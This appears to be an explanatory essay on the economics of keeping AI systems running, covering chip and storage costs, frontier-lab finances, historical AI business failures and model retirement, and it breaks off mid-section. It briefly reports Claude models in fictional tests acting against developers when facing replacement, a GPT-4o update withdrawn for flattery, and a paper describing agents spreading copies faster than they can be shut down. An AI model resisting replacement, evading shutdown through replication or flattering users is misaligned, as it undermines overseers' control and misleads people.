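# Do AI systems need an economic base to survive and spread?

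## What does it take to keep an AI system running?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and image generators are computer programs built around a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers that a developer has tuned by running data through it many times. The program answers a question by using those numbers in calculations on specialised chips, usually in a data centre. The chips use electricity and need people to maintain them. Subscribers and investors share the cost of running a commercial chatbot, while a small model on a home computer adds to the household's electricity bill.

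One forecast is that AI systems should last and multiply if customers pay for what they do, and fade away otherwise. This forecast combines claims of very different strength, which are hard to judge before settling what "an AI system" refers to and what its upkeep costs. If the forecast is right, customers will strongly influence what kinds of AI exist in the long run, even without coordinating.

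### What can last

A company might train a model and sell access to it. One customer, a travel agency, could then use the model to build a cheerful booking assistant named Marla.

At least five things in this story could last or disappear. The first is the weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. The second is the model as a service, which runs the weights on chips to answer requests. Each answer takes new computation, called inference. The third is the booking assistant, which is an agent, meaning a model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks over time. Much of what distinguishes it from other agents is its code, records and logins. The fourth is Marla, a persona, which is a recognisable character that a model shows because of its instructions or training. The fifth is the lineage, which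 consists of the model and its copies, modified versions and successors.

Suppose the company now stops selling access to the model. The service ends that afternoon. The weights stay intact on a disk but are dormant, meaning nobody is running them. The travel agency connects its agent to a rival's model and pastes in the instructions that produced the cheerful manner, so the agent and the persona continue without the original model. The move would go less smoothly if the company had trained the manner into the weights. The company could instead have kept the service open under the old name and swapped in a retrained model with a drier tone, which would have ended the persona but kept the service. If the model had been open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run its weights, strangers could still be running modified versions years after the company deleted its own copy.

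The difference between a single running copy and a lineage of copies matters most for agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that might one day cover their own costs, describes an agent that has money in its own digital wallet but runs on one hosting provider's machine. Shutting down that machine stops the agent, however much money it has. A set of copies spread across several providers is harder to stop, and according to the paper, it persists once new copies start faster than they can be shut down.

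### The inputs

Chips come first in the bill. Providers of language models meter their work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and producing tokens uses up processor time, memory and power. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, borrow a production function from economics to describe this. They write the quality of an agent's answer, Y, as

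Y = A · f(K, L, M) · e^ε

where A is the underlying model's ability, K is computing capital, L is the human labour that goes into working with the system, M is the number of tokens the agent gets through on the way to its answer, and the last term stands for chance. K and M can partly stand in for each other. A small model that reasons at great length may match a large one that answers straight away. So there is no single price for keeping an AI system going, because the price depends on how good the answers have to be and on how the operator chooses to get there.

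Agents raise the cost of running an AI system because they repeatedly plan, act and check, and each cycle uses more tokens. He et al. report that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27.0 trillion in March 2026.

The hourly rent for a chip usually covers its electricity, its cooling and the building around it. The industry measures its largest deals in power rather than chips. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a market study by SemiAnalysis, a firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing capacity, reports that AI developers sign four- to five-year contracts for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. Storage is a minor expense, as the prices below show. Staffing is a significant expense because engineers have to patch the software, replace failed machines, deal with abuse and send out invoices.

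An AI agent needs chips, logins, a means of payment and permission to use other companies' services. According to Qu and colleagues, a human sponsor supplies all of these today. If the sponsor revokes the credentials, the agent stops. Qu and colleagues list five running costs: model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers the total.

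Money does not guarantee any of this, because suppliers can refuse to sell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, has been in talks to rent 8,000 or more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its models to users. American export rules keep those chips out of China, and Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese firms, though the company has not confirmed this. Moonshot has demand for its models but has trouble finding a supplier that is both allowed and willing to provide the chips it needs to meet it.

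### Training once, inference every day

Training, the remaining input, differs from the others because a developer pays for each run only once. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips running for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost $54 million, before salaries, data and failed runs. That cost is the same however many users the finished model attracts. Inference costs start when the service opens, rise with use, and continue until the operator switches the service off.

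An operator deciding next month whether to keep a model online can therefore ignore the $54 million. The decision depends on whether the service brings in more than the chips cost, or more than the operator could earn by using them for other work. So a model can stay in service for years without ever earning back the cost of its training.

Continuing a model's lineage also requires training a successor, and somebody has to pay for that. To recover a $54 million training cost over two years, the imaginary model would have to bring in $2.25 million a month on top of its running costs. If it covers only its inference costs and no outside sponsor pays for the training, the model lasts as long as the service does and leaves no successor.

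### What service and storage cost

Rental prices illustrate the difference between running a model and only storing it. Cloud companies commonly rent out Nvidia's H100, an older chip, in machines of eight. At an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour, renting one machine for 30 days (720 hours) uses 5,760 chip-hours and costs $14,400.

The weights can be kept in storage while the machine is switched off. A trillion weights at one byte each fill one terabyte. Enterprise Storage Forum lists standard storage on Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States at $0.023 per gigabyte a month, so 1,000 gigabytes cost $23 a month, about as much as 70 minutes of service. (AWS's *Amazon S3* page counts 1,024 gigabytes to the terabyte, and on that count CloudZero, a cloud-cost software company, gets $23.55.)

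The example understates the hardware needed to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 640 gigabytes, and a model that filled a terabyte would need a second machine or compressed weights.

The result could change with a price other than $2.50, and quoted prices vary a great deal with the type of contract. SemiAnalysis tracks one-year contracts. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals with a median of advertised ones, but it doesn't name either index, so its figures deserve some caution. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports Amazon's list price for prepaid blocks of time. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites an index from the start-up Liquid Compute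 for a newer chip, the B300.

| Price basis | Per chip-hour | Eight chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $9,792 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $13,536 |
| H100, completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $15,782 |
| H100, advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $20,333 |
| H100, Amazon's prepaid blocks, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $34,385 |
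| B300, November 2026 (The Business Times) | $7.19 | $41,414 |

Even at the cheapest of these rates, service costs more than 400 times as much as storage, and at the dearest about 1,800 times.

Chip rental rates keep changing. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors in November 2026 that customers were renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rate, while the price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. An operator facing both rising rents and falling token prices has to get more tokens out of every chip-hour or lose money. Soon afterwards the market seemed to loosen, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. But no plausible change in rents would close a gap of several hundred to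 one.

Storing an AI system therefore costs far less than running it, and archival storage lowers the cost further. CloudZero lists Amazon's deepest archive at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, so the same terabyte would cost about a dollar a month, or some $120 over ten years if prices don't change. Sending a copy out of Amazon's cloud costs around $90, based on the $0.09 per gigabyte in one of AWS's examples. Running that copy on eight more chips costs another $14,400 every month. Copying weights thus costs very little, but a system spreads in the fuller sense, with more copies working for more people, only if somebody keeps paying for the chips.

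A model that loses its customers normally stops running, but this need not be permanent. Someone can restart it years later if they still have the file, software and chips that can load it, and a reason to run it. A system that is too expensive for its uses in one year may be worth reviving once chips get cheaper. Running a model can also cost more or less than the $14,400. A popular service needs many such machines, but a small model can run on a laptop at a cost its owner may never notice.

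### Three versions of the claim

With the costs in view, the forecast about paying customers splits into three claims:

- (a) A running AI system needs a supply of resources.
- (b) The system, or the product built on it, must earn that supply through an economic role.
- (c) Demand therefore shapes which systems, and which of their traits, last.

A running AI system needs resources because computation happens on physical machines that use power and wear out. Software therefore cannot run on the internet at no cost to anyone, but this does not establish who pays or why.

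Many parties could pay to keep an AI system running. The most obvious are customers. SemiAnalysis puts the annualised revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at over $25 billion in early 2026, up from $9 billion a quarter earlier. Investors also pay, and according to the same study, new capital raised by AI companies is one cause of the chip shortage. Sometimes the investor is also the supplier. Observer reports that some of Nvidia's customers need its financial backing to buy its equipment. A state can use taxes to fund a model that it wants for defence, research or prestige. Volunteers can run open-weight models on their own machines, and a thief can run one on somebody else's machines or cloud account. Other AI systems could pay too. In a design sketched by Qu and colleagues, all the copies of an agent draw on one shared wallet and pay their earnings into it.

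Only some of these payers are buying anything, so the claim about earning needs evidence. If "earning" covers whatever moves a sponsor to pay, including a volunteer's affection or a government's pride, then every running system earns its resources by definition, and (b) adds nothing to (a). Claim (b) could turn out false only if "earning" means receiving a dependable flow of resources in return for something the system delivers and others value.

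Timing is a further difficulty, because resources can arrive well before any earnings. Developers who sign five-year contracts are reserving chips for models they have not yet trained, counting on revenue they have not yet received. SemiAnalysis adds that the companies renting out the chips use such contracts to borrow. A loss-making system that is still running after two years is therefore weak evidence against (b), since its backers may simply expect to be paid later. Better evidence would be a system that runs for many years on continued support, with no revenue and no prospect of any.

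The claim about demand depends on still more conditions. Systems have to differ in some trait, that difference has to affect which systems get resources, and those systems have to pass the trait on to their successors. Imagine two assistants, one blunt and one flattering. If customers pay more for flattery, and developers train their next models to resemble whatever sold best, flattery spreads. It may not spread if developers decide the next model's manner by company policy, regardless of sales.

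Also, (c) does not simply follow from (b), despite the "therefore". Every system might have to earn enough to keep running, but if nearly all of them do, that requirement would eliminate very few. Systems might also be shut down for reasons unrelated to how the model behaved, such as a parent company's bankruptcy or a cancelled chip contract. And demand could shape which systems get built before anyone has earned anything, if investors fund only the kinds they expect customers to want.

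## What happens when customers do not cover an AI system's costs?

Claim (b) holds that an AI system, or the product built on it, must earn its resources. The AI industry has run short of paying customers before. In the late 1980s, the makers of one class of AI programs, and of the special computers that many of those programs ran on, lost most of their market within a few years.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

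The programs were expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. The best-known was XCON, which checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers chose the parts for a computer from a long catalogue, and their orders often lacked a cable or included a cabinet that was too small. *R1* (1982), by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, describes the program under its original name. One rule, roughly paraphrased, was to connect a disk drive with two ports to two controllers if the drive had no controller yet and two suitable ones were free. The program repeatedly looked for a rule whose conditions matched its description of the half-finished order, then carried out that rule's action. When the order was complete, it printed diagrams showing technicians where each part went.

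In *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989), Barker and O'Connor, who worked at DEC, put the net return from XCON and its sister programs at more than $40 million a year. But XCON needed heavy upkeep because DEC's catalogue kept changing. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987), Soloway, Bachant and Jensen counted 6,200 rules and estimated that about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. Any of these changes might interfere with other rules. DEC sold enough computers to justify the maintenance staff, but a firm that built an expert system for a smaller problem had the same kind of upkeep and much less to gain.

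XCON ran on DEC's own general-purpose computers, but many other developers bought Lisp machines. These were workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language American researchers used for most of their AI software. A Lisp program constantly creates new data, and the computer often has to check while the program runs whether an item is a number, a list or something else. Ordinary processors of the time needed many instructions for these checks and for reclaiming memory. A Lisp machine attached a small label to every item in memory to record its type, and its hardware checked the label while doing the arithmetic. It also came with programming tools that had few rivals. Buyers paid well over $50,000 for a machine that served one person at a time.

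Lisp machines, which were computers built to run programs written in the language Lisp, lost their advantage over general-purpose computers. Makers of general-purpose chips could spread their design costs over far more units than a Lisp machine company ever sold, so their chips improved faster. By about 1987, a Sun Microsystems workstation running Lisp software from firms such as Lucid could do much of the same work for much less money. People still wanted expert-system programs but no longer needed Lisp machines to run them, and several sellers of expert-system tools rewrote their products in the language C so that customers could use computers they already owned.

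Symbolics, the leading maker of Lisp machines, passed $100 million in annual sales in the mid-1980s but filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Competition from cheap workstations contributed to its failure, but so did its managers, who had signed long, expensive property leases during the boom and fought over whether to give up hardware and sell only software. Its rival Lisp Machines Inc. had gone bankrupt in 1987.

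Government money shrank at about the same time. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a programme on which the American defence research agency DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought little of expert systems and cut their funding. The cuts also hurt hardware makers, because university laboratories had bought Lisp machines with DARPA grants. The makers' commercial and academic sales had depended on the same enthusiasm, so the two markets were less independent than they seemed.

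The Lisp machine disappeared as a product, and so did most of the companies that made it. XCON earned DEC many times what it cost to maintain, but its rules described DEC's parts and had little value to anyone else, so it had no future apart from DEC, which Compaq bought in 1998. The techniques lasted much longer, since a published technique, like stored weights, can go unused for a time and still be used later. Charles Forgy had devised the Rete algorithm, a fast way of matching many rules against many facts, for the family of languages in which McDermott wrote XCON. Banks and insurers still use descendants of it in software that applies their business rules, and manufacturers still use programs that check whether the parts of an order fit together. Symbolics' operating system also outlived the company's hardware, because Symbolics produced a version that ran on a DEC workstation.

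### Watson Health and Alexa

IBM set up Watson Health in 2015, four years after its Watson program beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. It spent about $4 billion buying companies with medical data and software, including $2.6 billion for Truven Health Analytics and $1 billion for Merge Healthcare. The most publicised product was meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. Auditors for the University of Texas System found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent $62 million on one such system without putting it into clinical use. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published internal IBM documents in which specialists complained of unsafe and incorrect recommendations.

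The division had customers, but it made no profit on revenue of about $1 billion a year, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. Neither side disclosed the price, which Bloomberg put at more than $1 billion. The products listed in IBM's announcement included a drug reference, a database of insurance claims and software for medical images, but not the cancer adviser. The new owner renamed the business Merative and continued to sell its products.

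A change of owner can save a product that has customers but has never repaid its purchase price. If Bloomberg's figure is about right, Francisco Partners paid perhaps a quarter of what IBM had spent on acquisitions, so the same income would give it a much better return. IBM had other uses for the money and staff, and even a division with $1 billion in revenue could be a poor use of both.

Amazon kept its voice assistant Alexa going despite large losses in its devices business. It launched Alexa in 2014 with the Echo, a speaker it sold cheaply in the hope that owners would shop by voice. Many of them mainly played music and set timers. The Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported in 2024 that the devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. That figure includes products such as the Kindle, and nobody outside Amazon knows Alexa's exact share. According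 to the same report, Amazon's managers credited each device with some of the money its owner later spent elsewhere at Amazon. Whether Alexa covered its costs therefore depended partly on how much of that spending was attributed to it.

Amazon cut jobs in its devices business in late 2022, and in February 2025 it announced a rebuilt assistant, Alexa+. The new version uses large language models from Amazon and Anthropic. It costs $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Prime members. Amazon kept the name, the speakers and the customers' accounts but replaced much of the software that produced the assistant's answers.

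These cases were chosen because they are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Reporters write about products that lose billions, but seldom about a chatbot that a small firm switched off after eight months, or an unprofitable one that a university has run since 2009 because it accepts the cost. A fair test of (b) would take every AI product launched in a given year, with its revenue and costs, and count how many were still running five or ten years later. The causes are also hard to separate. Symbolics had bad leases as well as cheap competitors, and doctors' doubts about Watson's advice would have mattered at any price. The cases can still show how a lack of revenue leads to a system being shut down or abandoned, either because its owner finds a better use for the money or because its funders lose interest.

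### The frontier laboratories in late 2026

The companies that train the most capable models now depend on much more outside money. On 18 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, expected to burn through $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the company forecasts that annual revenue will rise from $36 billion to $350 billion and total $840 billion over the period, while computing power and infrastructure will cost $856 billion. OpenAI therefore expects to spend more on computing alone than its customers will pay it. Other costs of $262 billion, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, account for the rest of the shortfall. The Financial Times took these numbers from a company presentation, and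 OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI projects burning through $354 billion by 2030* (the headline is in Singapore dollars).

Newer figures have since come out, but their quality varies. Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public and had to publish its accounts. American rules require the annual accounts to be audited, but not the latest quarters. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (Financial Express) covers the period to June, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the third-quarter update. OpenAI has postponed its share sale and publishes no accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) uses leaked audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times verified. For the third quarter of 2026, the only figures come from press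 reports of what OpenAI told investors, such as *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026).

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | Audited, leaked (Zitron) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | Audited, leaked (Zitron) |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Told to investors, reported by the press (PYMNTS) |
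| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion | Company filing, annual (Financial Express) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Company filing, annual (Financial Express) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Company filing, part-year (Financial Express) |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Company filing, part-year (Nolan) |

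The revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The table leaves out net losses, which are far larger and a poor guide to running costs. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes that could turn into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

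OpenAI's 2025 accounts show that customers covered the direct cost of running its existing models, while investors' money went mostly to developing new ones. Revenue was $13.1 billion, and the direct cost of providing its services was $7.5 billion. Sales and marketing, at $5.7 billion, used up the difference. Research and development cost another $19.2 billion, of which $10.6 billion went to Microsoft, probably for training, in Zitron's reading. OpenAI's own adjusted measure gives a lower margin on the service, which fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

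If investors withdrew, OpenAI could in principle stop training new models and keep selling its existing ones, though customters might soon leave for a rival's newer model. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The rest use it for free, and subscribers, advertisers and investors cover the cost.

Anthropic has come much closer to covering all its costs, including training. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. In December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) had said the company was on course to break even in two years. Anthropic then made a loss in the third quarter, partly because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The company had also run short of capacity, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says it bought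 $5 billion worth of computing on expensive short-term contracts. Sacra, an investment-research site, estimates that the business generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026.

This may not last. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, although some agreements are conditional and the final bill may be lower. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the commitments. Customers could also take some of their current spending elsewhere. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and many large clients have no long-term contract. Nolan reports that price cuts and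 discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### How long can a bet replace revenue?

An investor who covers a company's losses is betting on an economic role that the company doesn't yet have. The bet makes sense if

p · V ≥ C · (1 + r)^T

where C is the money put in today, r is the yearly return the investor could get elsewhere at similar risk, T is the number of years until the payoff, V is the payoff if the company succeeds and p is the chance that it does. (This assumes that failure returns nothing.) Suppose an investor puts in $10 billion, wants 15% a year and expects to wait five years. The right-hand side is then about $20 billion. With a one-in-four chance of success, the payoff has to be $80 billion. If success slips from the fifth year to the eighth, the payoff has to be about $122 billion, even if nobody has lost any faith in the company.

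OpenAI's forecasts have slipped in this way. The Decoder lists the company's yearly projections from three dates, which add up to different totals for 2026 to 2030. In early 2025, OpenAI expected to take in $14 billion more than it spent over those five years. By the third quarter of 2025 it expected to burn $69 billion, and by early 2026, $179 billion. The first year it expected positive cash flow moved from 2029 to 2030. According to Tom's Hardware, the forecast burn reached $305 billion in May, then fell to the $278 billion reported in September.

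Investors stayed, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and at $1.25 trillion in a funding round it was completing by November. In the inequality, C and T had got worse, but investors had raised their estimate of V, or of p, by more. OpenAI had encouraged them in early 2026 by raising its projections of revenue through 2030 by about 27%. A company with growing losses can therefore attract more money as long as the market investors hope for grows faster than the losses. This also makes the funding fragile, because a lower estimate of V can end it even if the company's costs and customers stay the same.

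Some backers have a further motive to invest because they also sell to the AI company. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. Companies including Google, Amazon, Broadcom and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. Anthropic has promised to spend about $161 billion with Broadcom, $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. Because these suppliers can expect to get some of their investment back as sales, they are more patient than ordinary shareholders. But if Anthropic's customers stopped paying, the suppliers would lose money on both the shares and the orders.

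The money a company has already raised sets a rough limit on how long it can operate at a loss. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March will run out by 2028 on the company's own forecast, so it needs new backers or better results within about two years. Anthropic has longer, since it held about $132 billion at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company's own share of the public sale at $79.4 billion. The private sale brings the total to about $237 billion. With no customers, Anthropic could meet commitments of $70 billion a year for more than three years, leaving aside salaries and the larger bills that come later.

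A parent company with profits from other businesses can wait longer for a return than a company that has to persuade outsiders to fund it every year or two. Amazon covered Alexa's losses for a decade, but it was waiting for a return throughout, and when it rebuilt the assistant, it set a monthly price for it.

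## Why are working models retired, and which ones stay in use?

Amazon kept Alexa going for years at a loss. But AI developers also switch off models that work, have customers and may well earn more than they cost to run. By October 2026, Anthropic had retired every model it released in 2024.

### When a profitable model loses its chips

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips, each costing $2.50 an hour. An old model brings in $3 per chip-hour, a profit of 50 cents. A new model would bring in $6, a profit of $3.50. An eight-chip machine provides 5,760 chip-hours over a 30-day month, so its monthly profit is $2,880 with the old model and would be $20,160 with the new one. Keeping the old model on that machine costs the developer $17,280 a month in lost profit, even though the old model makes money.

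That loss is the opportunity cost. If the developer could rent more chips at $2.50, it would run both models, because both earn more than that. When it can't get more chips, running the old model takes chip time from the new one, so the old model has to earn $6 to stay in service. So even if claim (b) is right that a system must earn its resources, a model that does so can still be retired.

The example depends on customers waiting for the new model. The $6 is what one more machine would earn running it, which can be far below what the existing machines earn on average. Once the new model has enough chips to serve everyone who wants it, another machine would bring in no extra revenue, so the developer would earn more by using that machine to run the old model for $3. Retiring the old model also loses revenue if its customers leave for a rival instead of moving to the new model, although in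 a shortage other customers are ready to take their place.

A model with few users can be retired even when chips are plentiful. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one reading can serve many users' requests at once. If requests fall to a tenth of what the machine can handle, revenue drops from $3 to 30 cents per chip-hour while the rent stays at $2.50. Each extra model also adds work that doesn't shrink when fewer people use it. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, along with a more cluttered menu.

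The developers' stated reasons fit both cases. Anthropic writes in *Model deprecations*, its public list of retirement dates, that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 that it was removing two models with "limited usage" from ChatGPT to serve its newer ones better. An OpenAI email that a developer posted on the company's forum as *Deprecation notice* gave the aims as better reliability and a simpler choice of models. Neither company publishes revenue per chip for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which of the retired models were still making money.

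### Twelve months or a little more

Developers build products on these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises six months for most models, three for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, but may give less notice for safety or legal reasons.

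Most model names contain a date, usually a few days before the public release, so readers can work out how long a model was in service. The table shows this for a selection of models from the two companies' schedules.

| Model | Date in its name | End of general API service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
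| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027, planned | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026, planned | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026, planned | 16 |

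Anthropic has retired ten models with dates in their names, after a median of about 14 and a half months in service. The six from 2024 lasted between 12 and 25 months, and the four from 2025 lasted 12 or 13. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because some 2025 models are still running and will raise that year's average when they are retired. The company seems to treat one year as a minimum. In an early 2026 version of *Model deprecations*, it committed to keeping Opus 4.1 until at least 5 August 2026, and it retired the model on that day.

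OpenAI has been less regular. It gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o's API service would end on 14 October 2026, and a developer on OpenAI's forum complained that this was "without required notice". Other threads show why developers object to a replacement even when it scores better on tests. One developer feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game, and another wanted to keep a familiar synthetic voice. These threads are small, and most have fewer than 25 replies.

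When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have paid to fine-tune, which means training the model further on their own examples. A customer's version may still be doing valuable work, but the customer doesn't have the weights and so can't run it elsewhere.

Some models stay available after their developer's official retirement date. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models through their own clouds and set their own retirement dates. OpenAI tells developers that they may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model is shut down. We would expect this from the example, since a customer who pays for a whole machine covers what the developer could have earned by using it for something else.

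### Keeping the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the transcript. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

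Anthropic gives several reasons for retiring models more gently. Some users value a particular model's character, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models acted against their developers' wishes when they faced replacement, and the company hopes this approach will make such behavior less likely. Anthropic also considers it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

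Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its retired models costs little. The company had retired 19 models by October 2026. It doesn't publish their sizes, but if each took up a terabyte, storing them all at the cloud price of $23 per terabyte a month would cost $437 a month. The commitment lasts only as long as the company does, so even unused weights depend on the company's income.

Anthropic says it does not keep every old model in service because the cost and complexity of doing so rise "roughly linearly" with the number of models. Some readers of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, were unconvinced. One pointed out that OpenAI offered about a hundred models through its API, and another that starting up an old model once a month would need very little computing.

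The cost of keeping old models available rises with the number of models, but it may still be small. At $14,400 a month for an eight-chip machine, giving each of the 19 models one machine would cost $3.3 million a year. Ten machines each would cost $33 million, about 0.05% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. So chip rental can't be the main obstacle to a small service for enthusiasts and researchers. Staff time is more likely to be, because engineers have to adapt each old model to new hardware and software, and someone has to watch for misuse. Chips matter much more for a model that still has a large following, since a service open to everyone would need far more than ten machines. In 2025 Anthropic said it was considering keeping a few models public after retirement as these costs fell. It then announced in an update that Claude Opus 3 would stay available after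 retirement to paying Claude users, and to developers who ask for access through the API.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to like its warm manner, though the company withdrew one update to it in April 2025 for excessive flattery. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

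On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and OpenAI didn't give the total. If the total includes people on the free plan, who could no longer select GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. It would be a little over 1% using PYMNTS's later figure that 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay. Low use partly reflected people's preferences, but also the fact that OpenAI had made newer models the default, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to select it from the menu.

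OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Free users lost it in August 2025 and subscribers in February 2026. Business and education customers could keep using it inside customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and API customers have it until 14 January 2027. The groups that kept it longest had the most to rebuild and often paid the most. OpenAI hasn't explained the order, but it also gives organisations extra time with other models. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets them keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt their work.

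The protests gave subscribers about six more months with GPT-4o. They may also have affected its successors, since OpenAI says that the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which it added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If so, users' attachment did more to preserve GPT-4o's manner than to keep the model itself in use. But OpenAI gave this account while asking the same users to accept the loss, and nobody outside the company has measured how much of that manner survived. GPT-5.1 itself stayed in ChatGPT only from November 2025 to 11 March 2026.

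### Which models do users stay with?

Most users leave a model without protest, unlike GPT-4o's conspicuous admirers. The largest public source of evidence on how quickly they leave is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenRouter. *State of AI* analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records showed which model a customer used, when, and how many tokens it processed, but not the text of the conversations. OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers, and customers could switch between them with very little effort.

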